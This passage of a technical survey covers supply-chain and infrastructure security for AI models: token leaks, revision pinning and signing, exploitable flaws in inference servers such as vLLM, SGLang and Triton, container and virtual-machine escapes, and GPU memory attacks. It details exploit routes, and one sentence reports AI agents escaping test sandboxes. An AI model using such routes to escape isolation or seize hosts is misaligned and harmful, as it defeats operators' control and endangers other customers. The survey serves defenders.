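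The 2023 figures are therefore a poor guide to how many Hugging Face tokens are exposed today. Truffle Security's newer survey, *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of AI Training Data for Secrets*, covers credentials for other services and reports that Ayrey found 349 live GitHub tokens in Hugging Face's public datasets. Of these, 223 (64%) gave full write access to repositories. This matters to model users because much of the software that loads and serves models is on GitHub, so an attacker could alter the loader instead of the model. Hugging Face can cancel its own tokens when it finds them, but it has to rely on GitHub or the token's owner to cancel GitHub tokens.

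### Pinning an exact revision

Programs normally ask a hub for a model by name and receive the latest version. Pinning means asking for one particular version, which works as follows:

1. The developer chooses a version of the model and reviews it, including any Python files and the chat template.
2. The developer copies the version's commit identifier, a long string of letters and digits that Git, the version-control system behind Hugging Face repositories, calculates from the contents and history of the repository.
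3. The developer puts the identifier in the loading code, through a setting called `revision`.
4. From then on, the program requests that version alone, whatever the owner uploads later.

A pin protects against reused names and stolen tokens. An attacker who recreates a deleted repository normally cannot reproduce the old identifier, so the program stops with an error instead of loading the attacker's model. An attacker with a stolen token can add a new version, but pinned programs will not request it.

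The identifier must be the full one. A label such as `main` also counts as a revision, but the owner can move it to a new version at any time. Some models get their Python code from a second repository, and in transformers that code needs its own pin, set through `code_revision`.

Pinning does not help someone who chose a fake model to begin with. It also blocks fixes, so somebody has to review new versions and update the pin. Unit 42 recommends that organisations with sensitive systems keep their own copy of each approved model, so that deletions and changes on the hub cannot affect them. They should also search their code for model names, including in default settings and comments, where developers easily overlook them.

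### Hashes

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file. SHA-256, the most common kind, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 letters and digits. Changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different hash. Finding another file with a particular SHA-256 hash would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts by any known method, far more than all the world's computers could make.

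To check a download, the user calculates its hash and compares it with the one the publisher gave. The comparison is only as trustworthy as the place where the user found the published hash. If the hash is on the model's own page, someone who has stolen the publisher's token can replace it along with the file. An attacker would have to break into both the account and the publisher's website if the hash were posted there instead. Few people would check by hand every time, but a deployment program can store the hash of an approved file and reject any file that doesn't match.

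### Signing a model

A digital signature removes the need for a separate trusted copy of each hash. The maker signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, which cannot be used to sign. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group within the Linux Foundation, has published a specification and a tool for signing models this way.

1. The tool calculates a hash of every file in the model's folder.
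2. It lists the file names and hashes in a manifest.
3. The maker signs the manifest. This can be done with an ordinary key or with Sigstore, a free public service. With Sigstore, the maker logs in through an existing account, and the service issues a certificate that links a new key to that account for a few minutes. Sigstore also records the signature in a public log, where the maker can look for signatures that somebody else made in their name.
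4. The maker publishes the manifest and signature as one small file next to the model.
5. The user's tool checks that the signature is valid and that it belongs to the expected maker. It then calculates the hashes again and compares them with the manifest.

The user has to know in advance whose signature to expect. A fake Privacy Filter could have a valid signature from `Open-OSS`, and a tool that checked only for a valid signature would accept it.

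Signing covers the whole model folder, so it protects settings, templates and Python files as well as weights. A signature alone does not show how the model was made. The maker has to add signed statements about the training data, code and machines used, and users have to trust that those statements are true.

| Attack | Exact revision pinned beforehand | Signature checked against the expected maker |
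|---|---|---|
| Fake model under a similar name | No protection if the user pinned the fake | Fails the check, if the real maker signs its models |
| Reused account name | The program stops with an error | Fails the check |
| Malicious update with a stolen token | The program keeps the old version | Fails the check, unless the thief can also sign as the maker |
| `Mir2k`'s change of template | The command never appears, but the hidden program is still in the file | Passes, because `Mir2k` is the maker |

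Adoption of model signing is still limited. Nvidia began signing the models in its NGC catalogue with the OpenSSF format in 2025, which is manageable because it publishes all of them itself. On an open hub, millions of uploaders would have to sign, and users would have to choose to check the signatures. Until most well-known makers sign, a missing signature is not much of a warning, so users have little reason to check and makers have little reason to sign. A hub could break this deadlock by checking signatures itself and showing the result on each model's page, but users would then be trusting the hub again.

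Derived models also make origin harder to prove. When a volunteer compresses a signed model into GGUF, every weights file changes and the original signature no longer applies. The volunteer can sign the new version, but this only identifies the volunteer. A user who wants to trace it to the original maker needs a trustworthy record of the conversion, or has to repeat the conversion and compare the results.

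The main objection to signing is that a signature shows where a model came from, not whether it is harmless. Malicious uploaders can sign their work, and an honest maker can sign a model without knowing that its training data or a software package was compromised. This objection is decisive against treating a signature as a safety certificate but weaker against signing itself, because several of the attacks in this section depended on users believing that a file came from someone else, which a signature check addresses. Signing also lets a platform apply different rules to different makers. For example, a worker could automatically open signed models from a reviewed list of organisations and send everything else to stricter isolation. The signed models would still need some isolation, since a trusted organisation can lose control of its signing account.

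## Flaws in the services that process and serve models

Pinned versions and signatures help people who choose which model to use, but a hosting platform's own services have to open whatever people upload and respond to any request. These services also have permissions that uploaders and users lack.

A confused deputy is a privileged service that someone tricks into using its powers on their behalf. For example, a print service might have permission to read every file on a shared computer. If it prints any file a user names without checking whether that user may read it, anyone can get a copy of anyone else's letters. They don't have to break into the files, because the service reads them using its own permission.

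An attacker can manipulate a service on a model-hosting platform through content that the platform processes automatically, such as an uploaded dataset. An attacker can also send requests to a running inference server, the program that loads a model and responds to its users.

### Content that the platform opens by itself

Previews, format conversions, builds and scans start without anyone at the platform checking the file first, and each needs some power over other people's data. A preview service can read private datasets, and a converter can propose or make changes to a repository. A build machine saves the finished container to the location the platform will start it from. A scanner records a verdict that other services rely on.

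The simplest way to run such a service is to give it one standing credential that works for every repository. If a hostile file then runs code inside the service, the attacker can copy that credential and use it from elsewhere.

HiddenLayer's *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face* (February 2024) reported this weakness in Hugging Face's service for converting PyTorch models to safetensors. The service ran in a Space, where anyone could enter the name of any public repository, including someone else's. It loaded the repository's PyTorch file and saved the weights as safetensors. An official account, SFconvertbot, then offered the result to the repository's owner as a pull request (a proposed change that the owner can accept or reject).

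The converter opened the original file with PyTorch's standard loading function, which at that time ran any code in a pickle file. HiddenLayer submitted a model that contained such code. The converter normally stopped if the old and new files differed in size by more than 1%, but the model's code ran before this check and could replace it with a harmless function. The live service then converted the model and opened a pull request as usual.

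HiddenLayer confirmed that the container could contact outside servers, and saw in the source code that SFconvertbot's access token was in the container's environment settings. An attacker could have sent the token out and used it to propose altered weights to any repository under the official bot's name. The researchers did not take the token. In a Space they built to imitate the service, they found that a change to the running program persisted after a visitor reloaded the page. An attacker might therefore have used a single hostile model to tamper with everyone's later conversions and collect the tokens of people converting private models.

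That last result comes from the imitation, not the real service, and HiddenLayer offered no evidence that anyone had used the attack. Owners also had to accept each pull request before it changed anything, but this was a weak safeguard because people cannot check weights by reading them and had little reason to distrust a security improvement from an official account. The bot had made 42,657 contributions, and organisations including Google and Microsoft had accepted some of them.

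HiddenLayer told Hugging Face about the attack before publishing so that the company could close the service or add safeguards. PyTorch has since blocked the easiest form of the attack by turning `weights_only` on by default. Trail of Bits had already warned of the danger by 2024. The conversion tool's command-line version showed a safety warning that users had to dismiss, but the web version did not show it.

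A safer loading function does not fix the underlying design, in which the process that opened untrusted files also held a powerful token. An operator can separate the two jobs by having one process with no credentials convert the file and another, which never loads the original, publish the result. An attacker could then still corrupt the conversion of their own model, but the converting process would have no token to steal. The dataset workers in the July 2026 intrusion also processed hostile input while holding useful credentials.

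### How an inference server is built

Serving a large model to many users takes several cooperating processes. vLLM's *Architecture Overview* describes how they divide the work in vLLM, a popular open-source inference server:

1. The API server is the public interface. It receives a request over the web, loads any images or video that come with it, and turns the text into tokens.
2. The engine core contains the scheduler, which decides which requests to process at each step. It also manages the KV cache, a store of intermediate results that saves the model from recomputing the whole conversation for every new token.
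3. Worker processes, one for each GPU, hold the weights and do the arithmetic.
4. The API server sends the answer back to the user as the workers produce it.

A typical machine with four GPUs runs six processes, and one arrangement for eight GPUs runs 17. The processes exchange messages through ZeroMQ, a library that passes data between programs on one machine or across a network. Some servers also use shared memory, which several processes can read and write directly, to avoid copying large amounts of data. Other projects share this layout. AMD's *ATOM architecture guide* describes an engine inspired by vLLM that also connects its processes through ZeroMQ.

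Users need to reach only the API server. The other processes often accept any input they receive, because their developers assumed it would come from another part of the same server.

### Flaws that need a malicious model

An inference server loads models, so it can have all the loader flaws described earlier, along with some of its own. SGLang, another open-source server, runs on more than 400,000 GPUs, according to its developers. CVE-2026-5760 was a flaw in its reranking endpoint, the web address where users send a search query and a list of documents to be sorted by relevance. SGLang prepared this input by running the model's chat template in an unrestricted Jinja2 engine, so a template in a malicious GGUF file could run any Python code on the server.

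The attack worked only if the operator loaded the malicious model and somebody then sent a reranking request. CERT/CC published the flaw without a patch on 20 April 2026, after SGLang's maintainers had not responded. The maintainers accepted a fix nine days later, and version 0.5.11 runs the template in a restricted engine, according to Wiz's *CVE-2026-5760*. Researchers had demonstrated the same mistake in llama-cpp-python two years earlier.

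vLLM had three flaws in 2026 that let a model's code run without the user's consent:

- CVE-2026-22807 affected versions from 0.10.1 up to, but not including, 0.14.0. To find out which class a model needed, vLLM imported Python files from its repository without checking `trust_remote_code`. The code ran while the server was starting, before it could receive any requests, as Tenable's *CVE-2026-22807* explains.
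- CVE-2026-4944 was in version 0.14.1, which came after the fix. The files for two model families, NemotronVL and Kimi K2.5, always set `trust_remote_code` to true, so a user's refusal had no effect. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-4944* attributes this to an incomplete fix of CVE-2026-22807 and an earlier flaw.
- CVE-2026-41523 affected versions before 0.22.0, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-41523* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database. The developers had written a security check as an `assert`, a kind of statement that Python leaves out when it runs in optimised mode. Operators who turned that mode on also removed the check, probably without knowing it.

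SGLang could also fall back to loading weights with PyTorch's `weights_only` setting off when an operator told a running server to load new ones. The flaw, CVE-2026-15976, affects versions up to and including 0.5.15, according to *CVE-2026-15976* (2026), a notice from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute.

### Flaws in the public interface

vLLM's *Security* page explains that the server checks the API key, a secret that users send with each request, only for addresses that begin with `/v1`. Someone without a key can still use `/invocations` to run the model or `/pause` to stop the server from answering anyone. The maintainers recommend putting a reverse proxy (a gateway that forwards only approved requests) in front of the server. Versions from 0.3.0 until 0.22.0 also had a flaw that let people use the protected addresses without the key. *vLLM*, an entry in the security tracker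 of the Linux project NixOS, gives the flaw a severity of 9.1 out of 10.

The most serious flaw that an ordinary request could trigger was CVE-2026-22778, in vLLM versions from 0.8.3 up to but not including 0.14.1. The attack combined two bugs, the first of which was that vLLM's error messages for invalid images revealed some of the memory positions that operating systems randomize to stop attackers from predicting where data is. The second was a memory error in the software that vLLM used to decode video, which let an attacker overwrite data and take control by sending a malicious video. The attacker needed neither a malicious model nor an account, and requiring an API key would not have stopped the attack, because the `/invocations` address accepted the video without one. Servers without a video model were not affected, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026).

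Image handling caused a similar problem in October 2026. Versions of vLLM before 0.32.0 chose a decoder based on an image's contents, even if the sender had labelled it as a different format. A file labelled PNG could therefore be opened with Ghostscript, a program for an old printing format. An attacker could run commands only if the machine had a version of Ghostscript with a known flaw from 2024. vuln.today's *Vllm*, a running list of the project's flaws, notes that the person who reported the flaw demonstrated the attack only on the image loader and traced the rest of the route by reading the source code.

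Attackers could also exploit prompt embeddings, which let users send numbers to the model in place of text. vLLM loaded them with PyTorch's loading function, and PyTorch 2.8.0 had turned off some integrity checks by default. A malformed tensor could then corrupt the server's memory, which GitLab's *CVE-2025-62164* (2025) says might allow code execution. vLLM's first fix turned the checks back on while it loaded each tensor. But the setting applied to the whole process, so when a request contained several tensors, loading one could turn the checks off for another. vLLM 0.26.0 fixed this, according to NixOS.

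A server that downloads media can also become a confused deputy, a program tricked into misusing its own access. Users may send a web address instead of an image, and the server fetches it from inside the operator's network. If the address belongs to the instance metadata service or an internal database, the server may retrieve data that the user could not reach directly. This attack is called server-side request forgery. SGLang had such a flaw, CVE-2026-15974, which also let users read files on the server's disk. vLLM's maintainers advise operators to list the sites from which the server may fetch media and to stop it from following redirects, since an approved site could otherwise redirect it to one that isn't on the list.

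SGLang's flaw was one of six that CERT/CC published on 30 July 2026, when none had a patch. Another revealed the server's API keys to anyone who requested its status, if the operator had set only an administrator's key. A third let outsiders copy all of a model's weights from a server with no keys, through the feature that sends weights between machines. An attacker could steal a private model this way without any malicious code.

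### Messages between processes

In 2024, researchers at the security firm Oligo noticed that Meta's Llama Stack, a toolkit for building applications on Meta's models, used a ZeroMQ convenience function that unpickles incoming messages. Anyone who could reach the port (the numbered channel on which a program listens) could send a pickle program, and Llama Stack would run it. The researchers then found nearly identical code in other projects (Lumelsky, 2025, *ShadowMQ*).

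| Project | CVE | What its developers did |
|---|---|---|
| Meta Llama Stack | CVE-2024-50050 | Replaced pickle with JSON |
| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | Left the flaw in the old engine, which is off by default |
| Nvidia TensorRT-LLM | CVE-2025-23254 | Added a check that the sender knows a shared secret |
| Modular Max Server | CVE-2025-60455 | Replaced pickle with msgpack, a data-based format |
| SGLang | None | Made incomplete fixes |
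| Microsoft Sarathi-Serve | None | Had not fixed it by November 2025 |

Lumelsky counts vLLM's flaw as fixed because the newer engine does not have it, but according to the maintainers' own advisory, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2017*, they decided not to fix it. The old engine had been off by default since version 0.8.0, a repair would have required large changes, and the flaw affected only deployments that split one model across several machines. The decision seems reasonable for new users, but anyone who still runs the old engine has to rely on a private network for protection.

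Lumelsky argues that the flaw spread because developers copied code, and the evidence is strong for SGLang. Its vulnerable file begins with "Adapted from vLLM", and the project credits vLLM as one source of its code. Max Server borrowed code from both projects. Lumelsky gives no such evidence for TensorRT-LLM, whose developers might have made the mistake independently, since ZeroMQ's Python library provides the unsafe function. Whether the flaw was copied or introduced independently, fixing it in one project does not fix it in the others.

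SGLang shows how hard it is to remove unsafe unpickling one case at a time. In March 2026, CERT/CC published two flaws in which SGLang unpickled ZeroMQ messages from anyone, one in the component that generates images and video and one in the component that distributes input encoding across several machines. Version 0.5.10 fixed both. Another flaw, CVE-2026-7301, followed in May, in the scheduler for image and video generation. CERT/CC's *SGLang contains two remote code execution and one path traversal vulnerability* (2026) explains that the scheduler listened on all the machine's network interfaces by default. In July, CERT/CC's *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026) reported the same mistake in a subsystem that keeps backup copies of parts of a model. Each flaw affected only servers with the relevant feature turned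 on.

SGLang used a denylist in the places where it filtered pickle data, and one of the flaws from 30 July let attackers bypass it. The developers have begun to replace pickle with msgpack throughout the program, which would remove the cause. In late July, pickle was still the default, but operators could turn it off for internal messages.

LeRobot, Hugging Face's open-source software for controlling robots, had the same flaw, though it used gRPC, another system for communication between programs, instead of ZeroMQ. A robot with a small computer can send its camera images and sensor readings to a more powerful machine, the policy server, which runs the model and returns the next movements. LeRobot sent these messages as pickle data without encrypting them or checking who sent them, so an attacker on the network could run code on the policy server or the robot's computer. NVD's *CVE-2026-25874*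 (2026) lists versions through 0.5.1 as affected. The flaw had no patch when The Hacker News (2026) reported it in April with a severity score of 9.3. Hugging Face's safetensors format did not prevent it, because safetensors replaced pickle in model files but not in LeRobot's messages.

Developers leave internal channels unprotected for speed. vLLM's maintainers call all traffic between the machines in a cluster "insecure by default" and tell operators to put the machines on an isolated network. They also warn that PyTorch's distributed computing system does not authenticate connections, for performance reasons, and may listen on every network interface even when vLLM runs on a single machine. Leaving operators to secure these channels is defensible if they know they have to, but much harder to defend when the software itself opens the port to every network, as SGLang did in the March flaws.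 Anyone who ran the server with the affected feature on would have had to discover the open port before they could block it.

### Shared memory

Shared memory looks safer than a network port, because only programs on the same machine can use it. Researchers at the security firm Wiz got around this in Triton, Nvidia's inference server, by having the server access the memory for them. As Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* explains, Triton passes each request to a backend, a component that runs models from one framework. The Python backend exchanges data with the process that runs the model through a shared region whose name outsiders should not know. The attack had three steps:

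1. The attacker sent a very large request. Triton failed to handle it and returned an error message that included the region's full name.
2. Triton lets users name a shared region of their own, so that they can exchange large inputs and outputs without sending them over the network. It did not check whether the region belonged to the user, so it accepted the name of its own private one.
3. The attacker could then read and change the backend's internal data with ordinary requests. By corrupting that data or forging internal messages, they could potentially take over the server.

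Wiz withheld the details of the last step. The attack required neither an account nor a malicious model. Nvidia received the report on 15 May 2025 and released the fix, version 25.07, on 4 August. A month later, version 25.08 fixed another flaw involving the same region, although INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23329* (2025) describes its likely effect as a crash.

vLLM had a comparable flaw in 2026, CVE-2026-115912. When vLLM runs across many machines, it can keep processed images in a shared-memory cache and refer to them by position. Users could put false positions in their requests. A worker would then read the bytes at that position and unpickle them, which could run the attacker's code. vLLM has a setting that forbids insecure ways of decoding data, but it did not cover this cache. The flaw affected only large deployments whose operators had chosen this kind of cache, and version 0.32.0 fixed it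 in October. A firewall around the internal channels would not have prevented either attack, because the requests came in through the public interface.

### Exposure and known attacks

Lumelsky reports thousands of ZeroMQ ports open to the public internet, some of which clearly belonged to working inference servers. An open port does not necessarily mean a vulnerable server, since many programs unrelated to AI use ZeroMQ, and a server may use it without pickle. But the exposed inference servers show that some operators do not isolate these channels as the developers expect.

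There is less evidence of actual attacks. Wiz found no confirmed attacker behind CVE-2026-5760, although a working demonstration was public. vuln.today notes that neither of the vLLM flaws from 26 October 2026 is on CISA's list of known exploited flaws. Attacks on inference servers often go unnoticed, so a flaw's absence from that list is weak evidence that nobody has exploited it. Criminals may also have easier methods, such as the fake Qwen2 models, which needed no flaw in the server.

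The number of published flaws is a poor measure of risk. vuln.today lists 113 for vLLM, but 15 of the 20 from October 2026 mainly let someone crash the server or exhaust its memory. A project may also publish many advisories because many people examine it and its maintainers respond.

### Hosted platforms and self-run servers

The danger from each flaw depends on who chooses the model and who can reach the server.

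| Flaw | What the attacker needs | Fix | Where it matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGLang CVE-2026-5760 | A malicious model on the server and a reranking request | 0.5.11 | Hosted platforms |
| vLLM CVE-2026-22807 | A malicious model on the server | 0.14.0 | Hosted platforms |
| vLLM CVE-2026-22778 | Access to the public interface of a server with a video model | 0.14.1 | Both |
| Triton chain | Access to the public interface | 25.07 | Both |
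| vLLM CVE-2026-115912 | Access to the public interface of a large deployment with the shared-memory cache | 0.32.0 | Hosted platforms and large companies |
| SGLang CVE-2026-3059 and CVE-2026-3060 | Access to an internal port, with the feature on | 0.5.10 | Self-run servers |
| LeRobot CVE-2026-25874 | Access to the robot's network | None in April 2026 | Self-run servers only |

An attacker can upload a malicious model to a hosted platform and start it themselves, whereas on a self-run server the operator has to choose the attacker's model. The hosted case is not always worse, because a serverless GPU service already lets customers run any code in their own containers, and a flaw that lets them run code there gains them nothing. Such a flaw becomes serious when the platform's staff configure and run the server, keep credentials in it, or use it for several customers at once.

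Milder flaws that would matter little on a single-user server also become important when customers share one. In vLLM before 0.31.0, a user could sometimes receive an image processed for someone else, because requests could be made to match the same cache entry. Another flaw, in versions 0.8.5 through 0.31.0 with certain cache extensions, let one customer's request crash the engine and interrupt everyone else's.

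Internal ports are mostly a problem for people who run their own servers, since a commercial platform normally puts a gateway between its customers and the inference server. But the gateway filters only traffic from outside. If customers share a network, code in one customer's container can directly contact the internal ports of other customers' servers, and those ports may accept messages from anyone.

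## Isolating untrusted code on shared machines

A platform that runs customers' code has to assume that some of it is hostile, so it needs an isolation boundary between that code and the rest of the machine. The boundary's strength depends mostly on what the code can still reach, such as kernel functions, drivers and emulated devices. Each of these handles input from the attacker, so a flaw in any of them may allow an escape. A boundary that exposes fewer and simpler interfaces is therefore usually stronger. Even a strong boundary does not prevent the code from misusing credentials and networks that it can access without escaping.

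### Four kinds of boundary

A program in an ordinary container makes system calls (requests to open a file, use the network or start a process) directly to the host's kernel. Linux limits which files and processes the container can see, and a filter usually blocks the riskiest calls. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) reports that Docker's default filter allows 361 system calls unconditionally. A flaw in the kernel code behind any of them could expose the host. Daytona, a company that runs AI-written code for its customers, uses containers with Sysbox, a runtime designed to isolate them more strongly.

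gVisor, from Google, puts a second kernel between the program and the host. This kernel, the Sentry, is an ordinary program with its own memory management, file system and network stack. It handles the customer's system calls itself, and a helper called Gofer passes on requests for files. As gVisor's *Containing a Real Vulnerability* (2020) explains, an attacker who exploits a flaw in the Sentry controls only that restricted program and needs another flaw to reach the host. The detour slows down programs that make many system calls. Google's managed Kubernetes service supports gVisor.

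A micro virtual machine gives each workload its own complete Linux kernel. The processor keeps the guest's memory apart from the host's, and a small program on the host, the virtual machine monitor, imitates the few devices the guest needs, such as a disk and a network card. To escape, an attacker needs a flaw in the monitor or in KVM, the part of the host's kernel that runs virtual machines. Firecracker, a monitor from Amazon Web Services (AWS), comes with a companion program called the jailer, which AWS's *CVE-2026-1386* (2026) describes as a second line of defence. E2B, which runs AI-written code, gives every sandbox its own Firecracker machine. Kata Containers brings the same approach to existing container systems, but its containers start more slowly than Docker's, according to *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (2025).

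Dedicated hardware gives one customer the whole machine, so an escape exposes no other customer's work. The code can still reach the network, and changes to the machine's firmware could outlast the rental, so the operator has to restore the machine before the next customer uses it. The main drawback is that machines sit idle some of the time.

Andronchik and Lokhmakov installed five products on one Linux server and measured what their default settings exposed. They counted the different system calls that reached the host during a small data-analysis job. They also ran 28 checks for host details such as memory size or disk serial numbers.

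| Product | Boundary | Different calls to the host | Calls the filter permits | Host details exposed, of 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daytona | Ordinary container | 62 | No filter | 10 |
| gVisor | Second kernel | 41 | 84 | 2 |
| microsandbox | Micro virtual machine (libkrun) | 25 | No filter | 0 |
| E2B | Micro virtual machine (Firecracker) | 13 | 55 | 0 |
| Arrakis | Micro virtual machine (Cloud Hypervisor) | 8 | Filter present, size unknown | 1 |

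Daytona's result is worse than a carefully configured container would give because its default self-hosted installation starts containers in a privileged mode that turns off Docker's filter. Daytona's hosted service might give different results. The micro virtual machines also vary. Arrakis made the fewest calls to the host, but it let ordinary guest programs use KVM, which exposes the complicated code for running one virtual machine inside another. The study assumed an operator running untrusted code on its own server, so it did not cover attacks between customers. It also did not include GPUs.

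Sandboxes with stronger isolation take longer to start. In tests reported in *Goldilocks Isolation* (2025), Kata took about 2.8 times as long to start a new container as gVisor's slowest configuration, and Firecracker took about 3.5 times as long. The Firecracker figure includes time spent by the software that manages container images, so it overstates the time for the virtual machine alone. The paper also presents a competing system, Edera. A platform can hide the delay by keeping virtual machines ready, but they use memory while they wait.

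### Escapes since late 2025

Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431), a Linux kernel flaw made public on 29 April 2026, was the clearest recent test of these boundaries. Linux keeps copies of recently used files in memory, in the page cache. The flaw let a program with no special rights change the cached copy of any file it could read, four bytes at a time, without altering the file on disk. Containers on one host share this cache, so a program in one container could change what other containers read. In *Copy Fail*, Im (2026) showed that an attacker could get from a Kubernetes container to root (the account with full control) on the host.

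The flaw affected kernels going back to about 2017. Docker notes that a working exploit was public before many Linux distributions had a patch, and Microsoft's *CVE-2026-31431* (2026) warned that the exploit was already circulating.

Daytona's *Security Update* (2026) acknowledges that code in its sandboxes could reach the flaw and, on shared machines, change cached files that other customers could see. Daytona's own tests did not produce an escape to the host, and its logs showed no sign of an attack. The company patched its remaining machines or disabled the vulnerable kernel module within 12 hours. E2B's *Not affected by Copy Fail* argues that its customers were safe because each sandbox has its own kernel and page cache, so an attacker would have needed a Firecracker flaw as well. This is the vendor's own account, but it follows from the design.

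CNCF's *runc container breakout vulnerabilities* (2025) describes three flaws in runc, the runtime that Docker and Kubernetes use by default to start containers. All three let an attacker bypass runc's restrictions on writing to sensitive kernel files by using unusual settings for attaching storage. These settings could be included in a container's build instructions, so platforms that build applications for customers were exposed before any application started.

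In January 2026, AWS disclosed a flaw in Firecracker's jailer that could let an attacker overwrite files on the host. AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (April 2026) describes a memory error in Firecracker's monitor that might let a guest run code on the host. Running code on the host this way required root in the guest, a device option that is off by default, and further conditions such as a custom guest kernel. AWS said that none of its services were affected and fixed the flaw in versions 1.14.4 and 1.15.1. Vulners' *PT-2026-42534* lists a 2026 flaw in Kata that attackers could exploit only if the operator had turned off two protections.

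These flaws are much narrower than Copy Fail, and that supports the case for micro virtual machines, but operators still have to install the fixes. In May 2026, Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that E2B's published set-up code used Firecracker 1.14.1 by default, a version affected by the April flaw. The flaw would have mattered only to someone who had turned on the device option. Arrakis had not updated its virtual machine monitor for 471 days.

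AI agents also escaped from test sandboxes in 2026 without using a hardware flaw, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*.

### GPU set-up code that runs on the host

The part of Nvidia's driver that runs in the host's kernel allocates GPU memory, passes commands to the card and keeps customers' programs apart (Lin, Yan et al., *GPUBreach*, 2026). Programs in an ordinary container call this driver directly. gVisor can check a program's requests, but it has to forward them to the same driver on the host.

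The container also needs driver libraries that match the host. Nvidia's Container Toolkit adds them as the container starts. The toolkit has the host's privileges but works on customer-supplied files before some of the container's restrictions take effect. Wiz found two serious flaws in this process.

Updating the toolkit fixes the earlier vulnerability, CVE-2024-0132. The toolkit checked the location of certain library files in the customer's image and used those locations later. A malicious image could change the files in between, causing the toolkit to attach the host's entire file system to the container. The attacker could only read the host's files, but could still connect to Docker's control channel on the host and use it to start a container with full privileges. The attack worked only if the platform ran the attacker's image with the toolkit's older method of adding GPUs. A newer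 method, the Container Device Interface, did not use the faulty code.

Version 1.16.2 of Nvidia's toolkit fixed the flaw in 2024, according to Wiz's *CVE-2024-0132* (2024), but attackers could still get around the fix. Nvidia fixed the bypass, CVE-2025-23359, in version 1.17.4. Wiz found several vulnerable cloud providers, and at some of them an attacker could have taken over a Kubernetes cluster shared by many customers. The flaw also affected gVisor, because the toolkit did its work on the host, outside gVisor's second kernel.

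The later flaw, CVE-2025-23266, had a simpler cause. One of the toolkit's set-up programs ran on the host with full privileges but took its environment settings from the customer's image. As Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* explains, an image could use those settings to make the program load the attacker's code. The attacker only needed the platform to run their image, which is the service many GPU hosts sell. The Hacker News' *Critical NVIDIA Container Toolkit Flaw* (2025) gives the flaw's severity as 9.0 out of 10.

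Wiz reported the flaw on 17 May 2025, and Nvidia published its advisory on 15 July. Version 1.17.8 of the toolkit fixes it, and operators who cannot update can turn off the faulty set-up program instead.

Wiz concludes that containers "should not be relied upon as the sole means of isolation" and recommends at least one stronger barrier, such as a virtual machine. Wiz has a commercial interest in this advice because it sells cloud security, but it had also used container escapes to reach customer data at the hosting companies Replicate and DigitalOcean. If each customer's containers ran in a separate virtual machine, either toolkit flaw would give an attacker control of only that machine.

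### Data left in GPU memory

Customers who take turns on a GPU also depend on it to clear their data between programs. In *LeftoverLocals*, Sorensen and Khlaaf (2024) found that some GPUs from AMD, Apple and Qualcomm did not clear local memory, a small, fast area where a GPU keeps values it is about to reuse. A program could read whatever the previous one had left there, even if the two programs belonged to different users or ran in different containers.

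An AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT has 84 groups of processors with 64 kilobytes of local memory each, and an attacker could read all of it, about 5.5 megabytes, after each GPU program. Answering one question with a 7-billion-parameter language model takes many such programs, and the leaks totaled 181 megabytes. The researchers needed only the values going into the model's last layer. They repeated the final step with a public copy of the weights, which gave them most of the answer. The attack therefore required an open model that the attacker could identify.

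This flaw is mostly no longer a concern for platforms that use Nvidia cards. Nvidia said that its cards were not affected, possibly because earlier researchers had found similar leaks in them. Qualcomm released a patch for some devices, Apple fixed the flaw in its newer processors, and Imagination, another GPU maker, released a fix in December 2023. AMD was still investigating its options in February 2024, so anyone renting out older AMD cards should check whether they clear local memory. Developers can also protect their software by making each GPU program overwrite local memory before it ends, but they have to change every such program, and many are deep inside libraries.

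### Flipping bits in GPU memory

Rowhammer is an attack on memory chips. These chips store each bit as an electric charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. Reading one row many thousands of times in quick succession can drain charge from the rows beside it and turn a 0 into a 1, or the reverse. An attacker can use this to change data that the driver would never let them modify.

Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, were the first to do this on a separate graphics card. They attacked four memory banks on each of three Nvidia cards, for 30 hours per bank. The attacks flipped eight bits on the RTX A6000, a workstation card that cloud companies also rent out, and none on the A100 or RTX 3080.

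A single flipped bit can ruin a model. Many models store each weight as a 16-bit number, with five bits for the exponent. Changing the highest exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 2¹⁶, or 65,536, so 0.5 becomes 32,768. A flip of this kind reduced the average accuracy of five image-recognition models from 71% to less than 0.1%. Two of the four flips tested had this effect, while the other two hit less important bits and changed almost nothing.

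GPUHammer's attack on a model required the attacker and the victim to share a graphics card that had error correction turned off. In the tests, turning error correction on slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10% and used about 6.5% of the memory. Nvidia recommended this defence, and it stopped GPUHammer, but attacks on the same card improved quickly.

| Attack | Flipped bits per gigabyte on an RTX A6000 | Most serious result |
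|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer, 2025 | 16 | Ruined a model's accuracy |
| GPUBreach, 2026 | 45 | Root on the host, with error correction off |
| GPUThor, 2026 | 114,488 | Root on the host, with error correction on |

GPUBreach targeted page tables, the lists in GPU memory that determine which parts of memory each program may use. The researchers flipped a bit in an entry belonging to their own program so that it pointed to another page table. They could then edit that table to give themselves access to all the memory on the card, including other users' data.

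The attack moved from the card to the host by corrupting data in the host's memory that the card is allowed to change and that Nvidia's driver trusts. The corrupted data caused the driver to overwrite parts of the kernel. The IOMMU, a hardware unit that limits which parts of the host's memory a device can access, did not prevent this because the driver requires the card to have that access. The attack did not require another customer on the card, so giving each customer a whole card would not protect a host that runs the driver for them.

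Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, overcame error correction by causing far more bit flips. Memory chips have a built-in defence that looks for rows under attack and restores their neighbours. Earlier GPU attacks spent much of their hammering on decoy rows to mislead this defence. Lin, Qu and colleagues found that it acts only about once every 72 refresh intervals, so they hammered the rows that cause flips much harder in between. Some of the resulting flips landed close together. Nvidia's error correction can repair one wrong bit in 16 bytes and detect two, but it may treat three wrong bits as one and change the wrong bit.

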